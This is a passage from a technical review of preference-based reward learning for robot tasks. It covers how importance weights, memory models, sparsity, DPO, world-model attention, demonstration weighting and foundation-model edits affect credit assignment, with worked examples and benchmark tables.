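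The labelling instructions probably encouraged this pattern. They required annotators to rate a segment lower if the robot had fallen, even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other segment, so a fall could outweigh a whole segment's progress. This rule is reasonable for the task, but the peaks at falls do not show how annotators would judge without such instructions. The annotators also knew the method and its purpose, so the results need repeating with people who don't.

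### What the labels cannot separate

The predicted probability depends on weights and rewards only through their products. In the example, the four products for segment A are 0.005, 0.005, 1.7 and 0.005. The table shows different weights and rewards that give the same products.

| | Ordinary steps | Third step |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation: weight | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| First explanation: reward | 0.1 | 2.0 |
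| Second explanation: weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second explanation: reward | 0.02 | 6.8 |
| Product in both | 0.005 | 1.7 |

Both explanations give P = 0.83, so we could not determine which is right even with a thousand more labels for this query. With labels for many different segments, we can estimate the products more precisely, but we still cannot determine how to divide each product into a weight and a reward.

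The ambiguity matters for Preference Transformer because Kim and colleagues drop the weights when they train the policy. Suppose the robot can either perform the third step and finish, or avoid it and carry on for 30 ordinary steps. Under the first explanation, finishing earns 2.0 and carrying on earns 30 × 0.1 = 3.0, so the policy learns to carry on. Under the second, finishing earns 6.8 and carrying on earns 0.6, so the policy learns to finish, even though both explanations fit the same labels.

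Preference Transformer's design removes some of this freedom. The weights in a segment add up to 1, and the weight at a step can depend on later steps, but the reward can't. If a stumble has a high weight only when the robot fails to recover, changing the stumble's reward can't replace that weight. But a falling cup is already visible at the step when it falls, so either the weight or the reward can account for its effect on the label.

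Whether the policy should use the weights depends on why a few states decide the labels. If the annotator simply noticed some moments more than others, the weights describe the annotator's attention, and the policy should not use them. If the value of the task lies in those moments, the weights contain part of that value, and a policy trained without them will undervalue the drop. Zhang and Kashima keep the weight in the reward, so their policy may overvalue states that merely caught the annotator's attention. The masking and slow-playback tests described earlier can help a team choose between the two approaches.

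Before training a policy, the team can also predict held-out labels with the plain sum of the learned rewards and compare the accuracy with that of the weighted sum. Suppose segment A has a reward of 2.0 at one step with a weight of 0.85, and −0.5 at three steps with weights of 0.05 each. Segment B has a reward of 0.3 at all four steps. The weighted returns are 1.625 for A and 0.3 for B, so the model predicts that the annotator will choose A with probability 0.79. The plain sums are 0.5 and 1.2, so a policy trained on the rewards alone would favour B.

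Dropping the weights does little harm if such reversals are rare. If they are common, the team could train the policy on the products w_t r_t instead, but Preference Transformer needs the whole segment to compute w_t. This is no problem with recorded behaviour, but it delays the rewards for a robot that learns as it acts. In the tasks in the table above, the policies did well without the weights, and for the walking robots they nearly matched the scores for the true reward.

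Gao and colleagues take the weights from expert behaviour and keep them fixed while training the reward model. Fewer rewards then fit the labels, but any error in a weight causes an error in the reward. If the third step's weight is 0.425 when it should be 0.85, the reward model has to double that step's reward to 4.0 to fit the same labels. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists importance weights and the regret model as alternatives to the standard model. In the regret model, a serious mistake decides the label without any weights, because its advantage is very negative. A weighted model's good fit to the labels is therefore weak evidence that annotators weight the steps.

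The standard model has a similar problem even without weights. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well. Knox and colleagues prove by example that, when the labels contain no noise and always follow the summed reward, a reward function can fit every possible comparison perfectly and still lead to the wrong policy.

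Noise-free labels show only which segment is better, not by how much. For example, suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 3 is worth 1.5 on average, more than a certain 1. A learned reward function with values 0, 1 and 1.5 puts the outcomes in the same order, but under it the gamble is worth only 0.75, less than the certain 1. If annotators choose the worse segment more often when the difference in reward is small, their error rate reveals the size of the difference. Labels from a scripted labeller that never errs lack this information.

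### One label for a whole run

*Multiple-instance learning*, an older field, deals with a similar problem. The program receives a label for a *bag* of items, called *instances*, and must infer a label for each instance. In the usual version, a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive. A single key state can therefore decide the label, as when one dangerous step makes a whole run dangerous. *SafeMIL* (2025) applies this version to runs that people did not prefer.

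Such labels are more informative when a run is safe than when it is dangerous. If a run of 50 steps is labeled safe, every step is safe, but a dangerous label could be due to any of the 50. A comparison can't show that every step in a segment is safe, because the better of two segments may still contain a mistake. A team that cares mainly about rare failures could therefore ask whether anything went wrong in a clip instead of asking which of two clips is better.

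*TraCeS* (2025) uses labels for whole runs to learn how much each step contributed to breaking a safety constraint. In three simulated tasks, it produced policies that satisfied the constraint and earned about as much reward as those from RLSF, an earlier method that used slightly more labelled runs. This is evidence that the approach works with few labels, but it does not show that the approach correctly identifies which steps contributed to a violation.

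*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats a run as a bag whose label is its total reward. Its model uses an LSTM, a network that passes a memory, called the *hidden state*, from one step to the next. The model predicts reward from this memory and the current state and action, without importance weights. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true totals.

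In one task, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has picked up a key elsewhere. The reward model receives only the agent's position as input, so without memory it cannot distinguish an agent that has the key from one that doesn't. The table shows the mean squared errors for this task.

| Model | Error in total reward | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
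| Memory, predicts only the total | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts each reward | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Memory plus direct access to the current step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

A model that predicts the labels well does not necessarily assign credit correctly. The model that predicts only the total had the smallest error on the labels, but its rewards for single steps were about as inaccurate as those of the model without memory, though they varied a lot between repetitions. Early and colleagues computed these rewards afterwards by subtracting the predicted total at each step from the predicted total at the next step.

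Picking up the key decides whether the run earns anything, but the correct reward for that step is zero, so a plot of the rewards would not reveal the step's importance. Early and colleagues limited the model's memory to two numbers so that they could plot it, and found separate clusters for agents with and without the key.

A policy also needs this memory if the reward depends on it. When Early and colleagues trained agents on the true reward but showed them only the current state, the agents did poorly. Agents that also received the learned hidden state did nearly as well as agents given the true hidden information in most tasks, and better in two. Kim and colleagues tried the simpler approach of giving the policy the previous predicted reward. The average AntMaze score fell from 49.4 to 37.8, perhaps because they kept training settings suited to a policy without memory.

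Early and colleagues used a script instead of human labels. It gave the exact total reward of each run, which is far more informative than saying which of two runs is better. The method tolerated label errors. On all but one measure, the best memory model outperformed a model without memory that had correct labels, until they swapped the labels of at least 30% of the memory model's runs. The memory model that averaged 24.3 in AntMaze in Kim and colleagues' tests was this model, retrained on comparisons.

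Memory can also make importance weights meaningless. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies multiple-instance learning to multi-step solutions, treating each *prefix* (everything up to a given step) as an instance. If a prefix contains a mistake, every longer prefix contains it too. A model can therefore put all its attention on the last prefix and predict the solution's label perfectly without learning where the mistake is.

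Preference Transformer can also fit the labels without identifying the key states. Its reward at the last step can depend on the entire segment, so a weight of 1 on that step and a suitable reward could fit any set of labels that the network can represent. This did not happen in the two plotted segments, where the weights peak in the middle. To check for it in other cases, a team can average the weights at each position over many segments. If most of the weight falls on the last few steps even when the events that decide the label occur earlier, the weights do not identify key states.

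### Few relevant features and few decisive moments

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that fewer labels are needed to learn a reward model when it is *sparse*, in the sense that most of its parameters are zero. They describe each option by d known features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of these features, with only k of the d parameters nonzero. They measure the error as the squared difference between the true and predicted gaps in reward, averaged over the pairs that people compared.

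With n labels, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is of the following order:

- d / n if any number of features may matter
- k log(d/k) / n if at most k features matter

For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerators are 1,000 and 46, so about a twentieth as many labels are enough to reach the same error, up to constant factors.

This guarantee is for a method that tries every possible set of k features. For 10 features out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, too many to try. The practical alternative adds a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters, like the λ₁ penalty above. Yao and colleagues prove that this method's error is at most of order √(k log d / n) in general, and at most of order k log d / n if the features in the comparisons are not too strongly correlated.

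Under the general guarantee, using the penalty can take more labels than ignoring sparsity. Again without constant factors, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 6,900 labels with the penalty and 10,000 without it, but reaching an error of 0.05 takes 27,600 with the penalty and 20,000 without it. The better guarantee doesn't hold when two features always change together, which also causes the reward confusion described at the beginning.

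Tests on human comparisons of text partly support the theory. Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of a reward model with 2,048 features. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%, and the model kept about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. When they trained the whole network, accuracy rose by only 0.9%. The number kept also depends on the penalty, which they weakened as the number of comparisons grew, so it does not measure how many features people used.

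These results are about features and not about time steps. The model has one parameter per feature, and the same k features matter in every comparison. Key states do not have fixed positions. The cup may fall at step 12 in one segment and at step 40 in another, so a parameter for "step 12" would be useless. The two kinds of sparsity can also occur separately:

- Holding the cup upright is a single feature, but it may count at every step.
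- A collision may last for one step, but its severity may depend on hundreds of sensor readings.

Zhang and Kashima apply their penalty to the weights of states, and they use a trained network to compute both the weights and the features. The proofs don't cover either of these choices, or Preference Transformer, whose weights always add up to 1.

A team can come closer to meeting the theory's assumptions by using a fixed list of event detectors, such as programs that count drops, collisions and spills in a segment. With 1,000 detectors, each segment becomes a list of 1,000 counts. If only ten of the events matter, the reward is a weighted sum of the counts with only ten nonzero weights, and the saving applies if the other assumptions hold. However, the reward can't include an event that has no detector.

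### Sparse rewards without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred behaviour and lowers that of the rejected behaviour, both relative to a fixed reference policy. The policy's probabilities then serve as the reward. Researchers developed DPO for language models, which produce text in small pieces called *tokens*.

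The earlier paper *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) found that how the two approaches compare depends on how many parameters the reward and the policy each need. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gap can remain even if both have d parameters. In its example, the policy chooses two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. A reward model that searches for the best k features has an error of order k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of order d / n.

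A sparse reward can require a policy in which many features matter, because the policy has to take the future into account. The reward for a dropped cup may depend on one feature, whether the cup hits the floor. But to choose a grip, the policy has to judge how likely each grip is to end in a drop, which can depend on friction, speed, angle and many other features.

The proof covers only two tokens and assumes that the parameters for the second token are already known. The lower bound on DPO's error also holds only when the number of comparisons, n, is at least of order d², where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, this takes about a million comparisons, and both errors are tiny by then.

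Shi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the practical penalty than for the exhaustive search, which is impractical to run. With the penalty, the guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n). For k = 10, d = 1,000 and a million comparisons, this is 0.008, while d / n is 0.001. In this case, their bounds don't show that the practical version has an advantage, although its actual error may be much lower than the bound.

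Shi and colleagues trained a language model with 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO did. This agrees with the theory, but they did not vary how sparse the true reward was, so sparsity may not be the cause.

They also prove that the advantage can reverse. With unlimited data, DPO finds the best policy if the policy network can represent it, even when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward. In the key-and-treasure task, a reward model that takes only the current state as input has this limitation. DPO would help there only if the policy could remember whether the agent had picked up the key.

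## Taking the importance of states from a world model, demonstrations or a foundation model

A few hundred labels rarely contain enough information to determine both the weights of the states and their rewards. If the weights come from somewhere else, the labels only have to determine the rewards. Researchers have taken the weights from a network that predicts what happens next, from a recording of an expert doing the task, and from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad collections of text or images. Using any of these sources requires an assumption about which moments people judge by, and the reward model learns the wrong rewards where that assumption is false.

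### Attention in a world model

Verma and Metcalf use a *world model*, a network trained to predict the next state from past states and actions. They assume that the states most useful for predicting the future are also the ones an annotator pays attention to. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, works like this:

1. A transformer trains on the transitions that the agent has recorded, which requires no labels.
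2. For each segment in a labelled query, the program reads off how much attention the transformer gives to each state and action when it predicts what follows the segment. It averages these shares over the network's layers and adds the shares of the state and the action at each step. This gives an importance α_t for every step, and the importances add up to 1.
3. The program adds up the predicted rewards to get the segment's return R, and sets a target of α_t R for each step.
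4. The reward model trains on the preference loss plus a penalty for missing the targets:

L = L_pref + λ × average of (r_t − α_t R)²

Suppose a segment has predicted rewards of (1, 1, 1, 1) and importances of (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). The return is 4, so the targets are (0.4, 0.4, 2.8, 0.4). The squared errors are 0.36, 0.36, 3.24 and 0.36, which average 1.08. If the program holds the targets fixed during an update and λ is 1, the penalty pushes the third reward up by 0.9 and each of the others down by 0.3. These changes sum to zero, so the penalty moves reward between steps without changing the return.

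The importances are never negative, so every target has the same sign as the return, which is a problem when a good segment contains a bad moment. If the third step of a segment with a return of 4 is a drop, its target is 2.8, the highest in the segment. With rewards of (−1, −1, −1, −1), the target for the same drop would be −2.8. Labels on segments of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, so the sign of the target is largely a matter of luck early in training. If the drop gets a positive target, the preference loss has to correct it with other queries in which a segment with a drop loses.

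Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and three from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated bodies walk and run. A scripted labeller compared the true returns. Each score below is an average over all of training, divided by the same average for a policy trained on the true reward, so it also reflects how fast the policy learned. SURF extends PEBBLE by adding labels from the reward model where its predictions are confident.

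| Tasks | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, average of six | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DeepMind Control, average of three | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| – two-legged walker | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| – running cheetah | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| – four-legged walker | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The MetaWorld result looks solid, because Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE on all six tasks. On the door-opening task it reached 100% success after about 350,000 training steps, while the comparison methods needed about 550,000. The evidence from the DeepMind Control suite is weaker. Verma and Metcalf report a significant advantage over PEBBLE (p = 0.008), but their test apparently used more than one pair of scores per task. A paired test on the three task averages gives a p-value of about 0.2, and SURF did better than Hindsight PRIOR on the two-legged walker.

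In a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR did better than PEBBLE when 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels were deliberately made wrong. With 20% wrong labels, it even did better than PEBBLE did with none. It makes sense that a penalty computed without labels helps when labels are unreliable, but this result comes from a single task.

### Where the gain comes from

The penalty could help for reasons that have nothing to do with key states, and Verma and Metcalf ran several tests to find out.

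The first replaced the attention weights with equal weights, so each step's target was the average reward in its segment. This did about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better. Redistributing the return is therefore not enough by itself, and the pattern of the weights matters.

Another test gave the reward model knowledge of the environment's dynamics but no importance weights. An extra loss trained the network to represent two states as similar if they have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This improved on PEBBLE but didn't match Hindsight PRIOR, so knowledge of the dynamics explains only part of Hindsight PRIOR's gain.

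Finally, they made λ so large that the preference labels had no influence, and the policy learned nothing useful. This is because, under the formula, rewards of zero everywhere meet all the targets exactly, and so does any positive or negative multiple of the importances, so only the labels can determine whether an important state is good or bad.

A further test is harder to interpret. Verma and Metcalf rescaled the importances in each segment to run from 0 to 1 and then applied a softmax, which they say amplifies the differences. The results didn't change, and they conclude that the weights don't need to be made less equal. But a softmax of numbers between 0 and 1 can't make the largest weight more than e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. In the example above, this procedure turns (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) into (0.17, 0.17, 0.48, 0.17), which is flatter. It amplifies differences only if the raw weights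 were nearly equal.

The main assumption is also weaker than it looks in these nine tasks. The world model receives the simulator's full internal state, so the latest state and action are in principle enough to predict the next state, and the network does not have to attend to a decisive moment 30 steps earlier. Verma and Metcalf do find cases where it does. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, attention falls on the moment the character jumps off a platform towards a rope. But these examples are hand-picked, and there were no human labels to compare them with.

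The method is likely to fail on events that matter to people but hardly change what happens next. If the robot arm brushes against a person's hand and carries on to the shelf, the world model can predict the rest of the run without using the contact, so the contact gets little importance. The method can also give too much importance to a turn that changes the arm's whole path, because the turn is useful for prediction even if the annotator doesn't care which way the arm goes. Verma and Metcalf say the main limitation of their work is that the states important to the world model can differ from those important to a person.

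### An earlier version with symbols

The idea first appeared in a small study by Verma and Metcalf (2022), *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. An agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid, and a scripted labeller preferred the segment that stayed closer to the goal on average. The program computed importance from symbols such as "at the top edge" instead of raw observations, on the grounds that people also reason in such terms.

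This version compared the attention weights directly with a softmax of the predicted rewards, so a state with more attention had to have a higher reward, which would be wrong for a drop. A second network therefore took both segments as input and predicted the label, and the program measured how sensitive the prediction was to each state. The program made these sensitivities zero or negative in the segment that the network predicted would lose. With this network, unlike with a world model, a state's importance can depend on what happened in the other segment.

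The method learned a reward that led the agent to the goal from 40 queries with eight-step segments, while PEBBLE needed 96 queries. Neither method succeeded with segments of three or five steps.

Most of this saving may have come from the sign of the rewards. The true reward was negative in every cell away from the goal, but PEBBLE learned positive rewards everywhere, so the agent had no reason to finish. When Verma and Metcalf forced all predicted rewards to lie between −1 and 0, both methods found the best route. The symbolic method still recovered the shape of the reward better (its distance from the true reward was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE), but solving the task no longer required this.

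### Similarity to a demonstration

Gao and colleagues assume that the important steps are the ones that resemble what an expert does. Their method, search-based preference weighting, needs at least one recording of the task done well:

1. For each step of a segment, the program searches the demonstration for the most similar combination of state and action, and records the distance d_t.
2. It turns the distances into weights: w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j / τ).
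3. The reward model trains on the usual preference loss, with the weighted sum of rewards in place of the plain sum.

The temperature τ determines how strongly the weights favour the closest matches. For distances of (0.1, 1, 1) and τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 0.82, 0.14 and 0.14, and the weights are (0.75, 0.12, 0.12). As τ grows, the weights approach equality.

Gao and colleagues tested this on eight MetaWorld tasks with one demonstration from a trained policy and 100 or 200 scripted labels. The policies learned only from recorded behaviour. Each table cell gives the success rate in percent, first with 100 labels and then with 200. LiRE is a method that learns from ranked lists of segments.

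| Task | Equal weights | Preference Transformer | LiRE | Demonstration weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug a peg | 32.8 / 28.4 | 32.4 / 32.4 | 34.8 / 39.6 | 45.2 / 63.2 |
| Close a box | 1.6 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 16.8 / 25.6 | 46.8 / 41.2 |
| Sweep | 40.4 / 23.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 46.4 / 28.4 | 50.0 / 74.8 |
| Sweep into a hole | 32.4 / 24.8 | 45.6 / 54.4 | 54.8 / 56.0 | 57.6 / 64.4 |
| Pull a handle | 30.0 / 27.4 | 21.6 / 24.8 | 61.2 / 65.4 | 53.2 / 59.0 |
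| Turn a dial | 34.0 / 44.0 | 26.4 / 43.2 | 44.8 / 50.4 | 46.4 / 48.4 |
| Open a drawer | 92.4 / 94.8 | 72.4 / 83.2 | 80.0 / 90.0 | 99.2 / 100.0 |
| Pull a lever | 98.0 / 95.2 | 75.6 / 72.8 | 94.8 / 93.2 | 98.4 / 98.4 |
| Average | 45 / 42 | 34 / 39 | 54 / 56 | 62 / 69 |

Many of these figures have standard deviations above 10 percentage points over five training runs, so small differences mean little, but the advantage in closing the box is far too large to be noise.

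Preference Transformer almost never closed the box and never completed the sweeping task, where equal weights succeeded in 40.4% of attempts with 100 labels. Learned weights can evidently do worse than equal ones. Gao and colleagues think Preference Transformer's network is too complex for so few labels, but its near-zero success at closing the box may also depend on the queries. With 200 labels from people, it closed the box in 19.2% of attempts. The segments in that test came from policies of different skill levels, so the annotators probably saw clearer contrasts than random queries offer.

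In the human test, the demonstration weights reached 56.4% for closing the box, and 70.0% against 39.2% for sweeping into a hole. These are among the few results in this area that use human labels. But the test didn't compare them with equal weights, and Gao and colleagues describe the annotators only as experienced.

A fair objection is that the demonstration gives this method information that the others lack. Gao and colleagues therefore gave the same demonstration to several other methods:

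- Training the policy to imitate the demonstration first, and then on the learned reward, gave an average of 42% with 100 labels.
- Training the reward model first on similarity to the demonstration gave 30%.
- Adding artificial comparisons in which the demonstration wins gave 47%.

None of these did much better than equal weights without a demonstration, at 45%, so the weights appear to be a good use of the demonstration. Without any labels, rewarding the robot only for staying close to the demonstration worked in 54.4% of attempts at the sweeping task, slightly more than the demonstration weights with 100 labels. But with this reward, the robot almost never closed the box, opened the drawer or pulled the lever.

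Gao and colleagues also put their weights into the penalty from Hindsight PRIOR. With 200 labels, this gave 36.8% for sweeping (compared with 74.8% for the weighted sum), 32.8% for pulling the handle (compared with 59.0%) and 38.4% for turning the dial (compared with 48.4%). They attribute the gap to a conflict between the penalty and the preference loss. Another possible cause is that the penalty gives all targets in a segment the same sign, which is a problem wherever the weights come from.

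### Whether the standard loss stops too early

The standard loss keeps widening the gap between two segments after the preferred one scores higher, but its gradient shrinks, so the practical concern is how fast the gap still grows. Gao and colleagues justify the weights partly by claiming, incorrectly, that the loss stops separating the segments at that point.

Let m be the lead of the preferred segment in return, so that 1 − P = 1 / (1 + e^m). If each update raises the lead in proportion to this push, then

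dm/dt = c / (1 + e^m)

and the time needed to reach a lead of m from zero is (m + e^m − 1) / c. In units of 1/c, a lead of 1 takes 2.7, a lead of 5 takes 152, and a lead of 10 takes 22,035. Going from 5 to 10 therefore takes about 144 times as long as getting to 5. The claim is false as a statement about the loss but close to true for a training run of ordinary length.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found similar flattening in two tasks with a simulated walker. The rewards from a standard model clustered in the middle of the range, whereas the true rewards were spread out. In the peg task, Gao and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of learned and true rewards, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 4.46 with equal weights and 0.48 with demonstration weights.

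Part of this improvement could come from averaging rather than the demonstration. Weights that add up to 1 turn the return into a weighted average. If one 50-step segment earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, it leads by 5 in the plain sum but by only 0.1 in the average. With the average, P is 0.52, so the loss still pushes the segments apart with almost its full strength.

The test of different temperatures helps to separate the two explanations, because at an infinite temperature all weights are equal but the return is still an average. Gao and colleagues report clearly lower success rates there than at any of the finite temperatures they tried, with the best results at 0.7. However, they describe the infinite setting as identical to the standard model, which uses a plain sum. If they reused the standard model's results for this setting, the test doesn't rule out an effect of averaging.

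### A crash that no expert step resembles

An expert doesn't crash, so a crash is far from every step in the demonstration and gets almost no weight. Segment B from the cup example has four harmless steps and then the drop. Suppose each harmless step is at a distance of 0.1 from the demonstration and the drop is at a distance of 2. At τ = 0.5, the drop gets a weight of 0.006 and each harmless step gets 0.249. With P = 0.5, the reward for the drop goes down by 0.003 and the reward for each harmless step by 0.124, about 45 times as much.

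The reward model can still learn from this label. In segment A, all five steps resemble the demonstration, so each has a weight of 0.2 and gains 0.1. Setting the cup on the shelf gains 0.1 from A and loses nothing from B. The policy then avoids drops because they stop it from earning the reward for placing the cup there. This is probably why the method works in the MetaWorld tasks, where a failure usually means the robot doesn't reach the goal.

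This approach stops working when the robot can make a serious mistake and still reach the goal. Suppose the cup arrives safely in both segments, but in one the arm hits a person's hand on the way. The collision is the only difference that matters, but it has almost no weight, so the reward model will fit the label using some irrelevant difference in how the arm moved. Gao and colleagues' main experiments contain no task of this kind.

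Reversing the weights in rejected segments, so that the steps least like the expert's get the most weight, would ruin the training signal. A reward model could give +1 to every expert-like step and −1 to every unusual one. If both segments contain steps of both kinds, the preferred segment would always have a weighted return near +1 and the rejected one near −1, so the model would fit every label equally well, even if all the labels were wrong.

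A safer change is to take half of each weight from the demonstration and half from equal weighting. The drop then has a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.006, and its reward goes down by about 0.05. A team could also add recordings of known failures to the examples that the program searches. A drop would then have a close match and a high weight, and the labels would still determine whether its reward goes up or down. Neither change has published results in this setting, so a team would have to test them.

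A single demonstration also shows only one way to do the task. If the expert lifts the cup by its handle, a good grip around the rim may be far from every step of the demonstration and so receive little weight, even if that grip decided the label.

### Edited recordings from a foundation model

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses foundation models both to find the decisive steps and to provide the labels, with no human labellers. A language model reads the recorded numbers of both segments, and a vision-language model receives selected frames. Each model answers several times with the segments in different orders, and a set of weighted logical rules combines the answers.

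The frames come from moments when the robot almost stops, when its motion changes abruptly, and when a statistical test detects the start of a new phase. This gives about 10 to 20 frames per run on MetaWorld. This selection treats pauses as important, whereas Ni and colleagues' filter for distinct movements tends to discard them.

To assign credit, the program makes a worse copy of a good segment:

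1. When one segment clearly wins, the language model lists the steps in it that caused the preference.
2. It changes one of these steps slightly, for example by closing the gripper a little late, and may smooth two or three steps on either side.
3. The program discards copies with large changes and asks the language model to confirm that the copy is worse than the original.
4. The reward model trains on the original against the copy.

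The loss for these pairs is L_pref + λ L_edit, with

L_edit = Σ over edited steps of log(1 + exp(r'_t − r_t)) + Σ over other steps of (r_t − r'_t)²

where r_t is the predicted reward in the original and r'_t the one in the copy. The first sum pushes the rewards apart at the edited steps, and the second keeps them equal everywhere else. If the edited step has a reward of 1.0 in the original and 0.4 in the copy, it contributes log(1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.44. Three neighbouring steps that differ by 0.2 each contribute 0.12 in total.

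When two segments differ in only one step, adding L_edit just makes the pair count more. All the other rewards are identical, so the second sum is zero and the difference in return is r'_t − r_t. The ordinary preference loss for the pair is therefore also log(1 + exp(r'_t − r_t)), and the standard model already assigns credit correctly. L_edit does more than this when smoothing has altered the neighbouring steps or when several steps are edited.

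Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that removing the extra loss clearly lowered the final success rate, even when they kept the edited copies. This held in both tasks where they removed components, opening a door and picking up an object. The higher weight on edited pairs may explain some of the drop. A run with a larger weight and no extra loss could have tested this.

The method relies on a language model to identify the steps that decided the label, and a language model also confirms that the edited copy is worse. If the model wrongly identifies an early turn as decisive, it can edit that turn and then confirm its own mistake. The copies may also be physically impossible. For example, a gripper that closes too late misses the cup, but the later frames of the copy still show the cup in the air. The reward model then learns that the late grasp is bad, as intended, but not what would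 normally follow from it.

Before training starts, the language model also writes programs that attempt the task in different ways. These attempts provide useful behavior to compare in the first queries, since an untrained policy mostly moves at random. Without them, early learning was slower but the final result was similar.

Across two locomotion tasks and six robot-arm tasks, the method beat the other methods that get labels from foundation models. It came close to PEBBLE trained on labels from the true reward, and beat it at sweeping an object into a target and inserting a peg. PEBBLE had neither the synthetic attempts nor the edited copies, so this doesn't mean that the method's labels were better than the true ones. Replacing GPT-4o with its smaller version cut costs by 94% and performance by 16 to 26%.

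None of this tests whether people would pick the same decisive steps. Having annotators mark the decisive step in a hundred queries, then counting how often the language model selects a step nearby, would be an easy way to check.

### Saving labels without key states

These methods all try to learn more from each label by concentrating credit on a few steps. An alternative approach weights all steps equally and gives the reward model a better description of the states, so that what it learns from one label applies to more situations.

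*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) trains the early layers of the reward model to predict a representation of the next state, using every transition the agent has experienced. A single linear layer on top then learns the reward from the labels. Two actions that lead to similar outcomes have similar representations, so a label about one also changes the reward for the other.

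The table shows scores relative to a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over training and ten runs, with a scripted labeller.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | With dynamics, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues say that 50 labels with their method match 500 without it. In these figures, that holds for the four-legged walker, nearly holds for the two-legged one and does not hold for the cheetah. Still, the method triples the walker's score with 50 labels, a larger effect than any in the Hindsight PRIOR experiments, though the number of labels differs too much for a direct comparison. As a control, Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one based on altered images, and the replacement task hardly helped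 when labels were scarce.

The gains were smaller on MetaWorld. With 2,500 labels, the score for pressing a button rose from 0.37 to 0.49 and the score for sweeping from 0.15 to 0.21. These results come from a variant that has to pick the true next state from several candidates. The variant in the table failed on MetaWorld because it learned to represent every state the same way, which makes prediction trivial. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to successive observations of a robot arm being very similar. This is a problem because key states seem most likely in tasks where an arm moves slowly until something decisive happens.

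Yang and colleagues go further and do without a reward model. Two networks first train on recorded behaviour without any labels. One turns each state into a list of numbers, b(s), and the other predicts which states the agent will visit later. A policy trained alongside them takes a list z as input, and different values of z make it pursue different goals. The labels then only have to identify the right z:

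P = exp(sim(z, b(A))) / [exp(sim(z, b(A))) + exp(sim(z, b(B)))]

Here b(A) is the unweighted average of b(s) over the steps in segment A, and sim is the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. Because b(s) is held fixed, the search covers a few hundred numbers instead of all the parameters of a network. The full method then adjusts the networks to the labels.

With 2,000 scripted labels, the average score in four tasks with the two-legged walker was 763, compared with 254 for the best rival method. For the four-legged walker, it was 847 compared with 631. With 200 labels, the four-legged walker's performance fell by only about 10%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the representation. When Yang and colleagues kept it but used an ordinary reward model, the scores were still 601 and 714.

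The results with human labels are less striking. In two tasks where a robot hand manipulates a pen, the method scored 70.2 and 89.0, while the better rival scored 76.3 and 75.1. In a button-pressing task, it succeeded in 71.2% of attempts and LiRE in 70.0%. It failed almost completely (a score of 6.2) when a simulated point had to reach the bottom right corner of a square, because the point rarely went there in the recordings.

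Plain averaging has a weakness if one step decides the label. Suppose two segments of 50 steps differ in only one step, all the lists b(s) have the same length, and those for the ordinary steps point in nearly the same direction. The different step can then change the similarity by only about 0.04, so P stays between 0.49 and 0.51 whatever the label. A drop that leaves the cup on the floor for the next 20 steps is much easier to learn, because it changes 21 of the 50 entries in the average. The problem is worst for brief events with no lasting effect, such as touching a person's hand.

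The walking and running tasks can't reveal this weakness, since the robot earns some reward at nearly every step. The demonstration weights did best in tasks such as closing a box, where equal weights failed. Neither set of scores therefore shows that one approach is generally better. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Verma and Metcalf's test with dynamics alone, which did worse than their importance weights, but they used a different loss from Metcalf and colleagues. A team could combine the two approaches, for instance by replacing the plain average of b(s) with a weighted one.

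## Doing the same for text and for long agent runs

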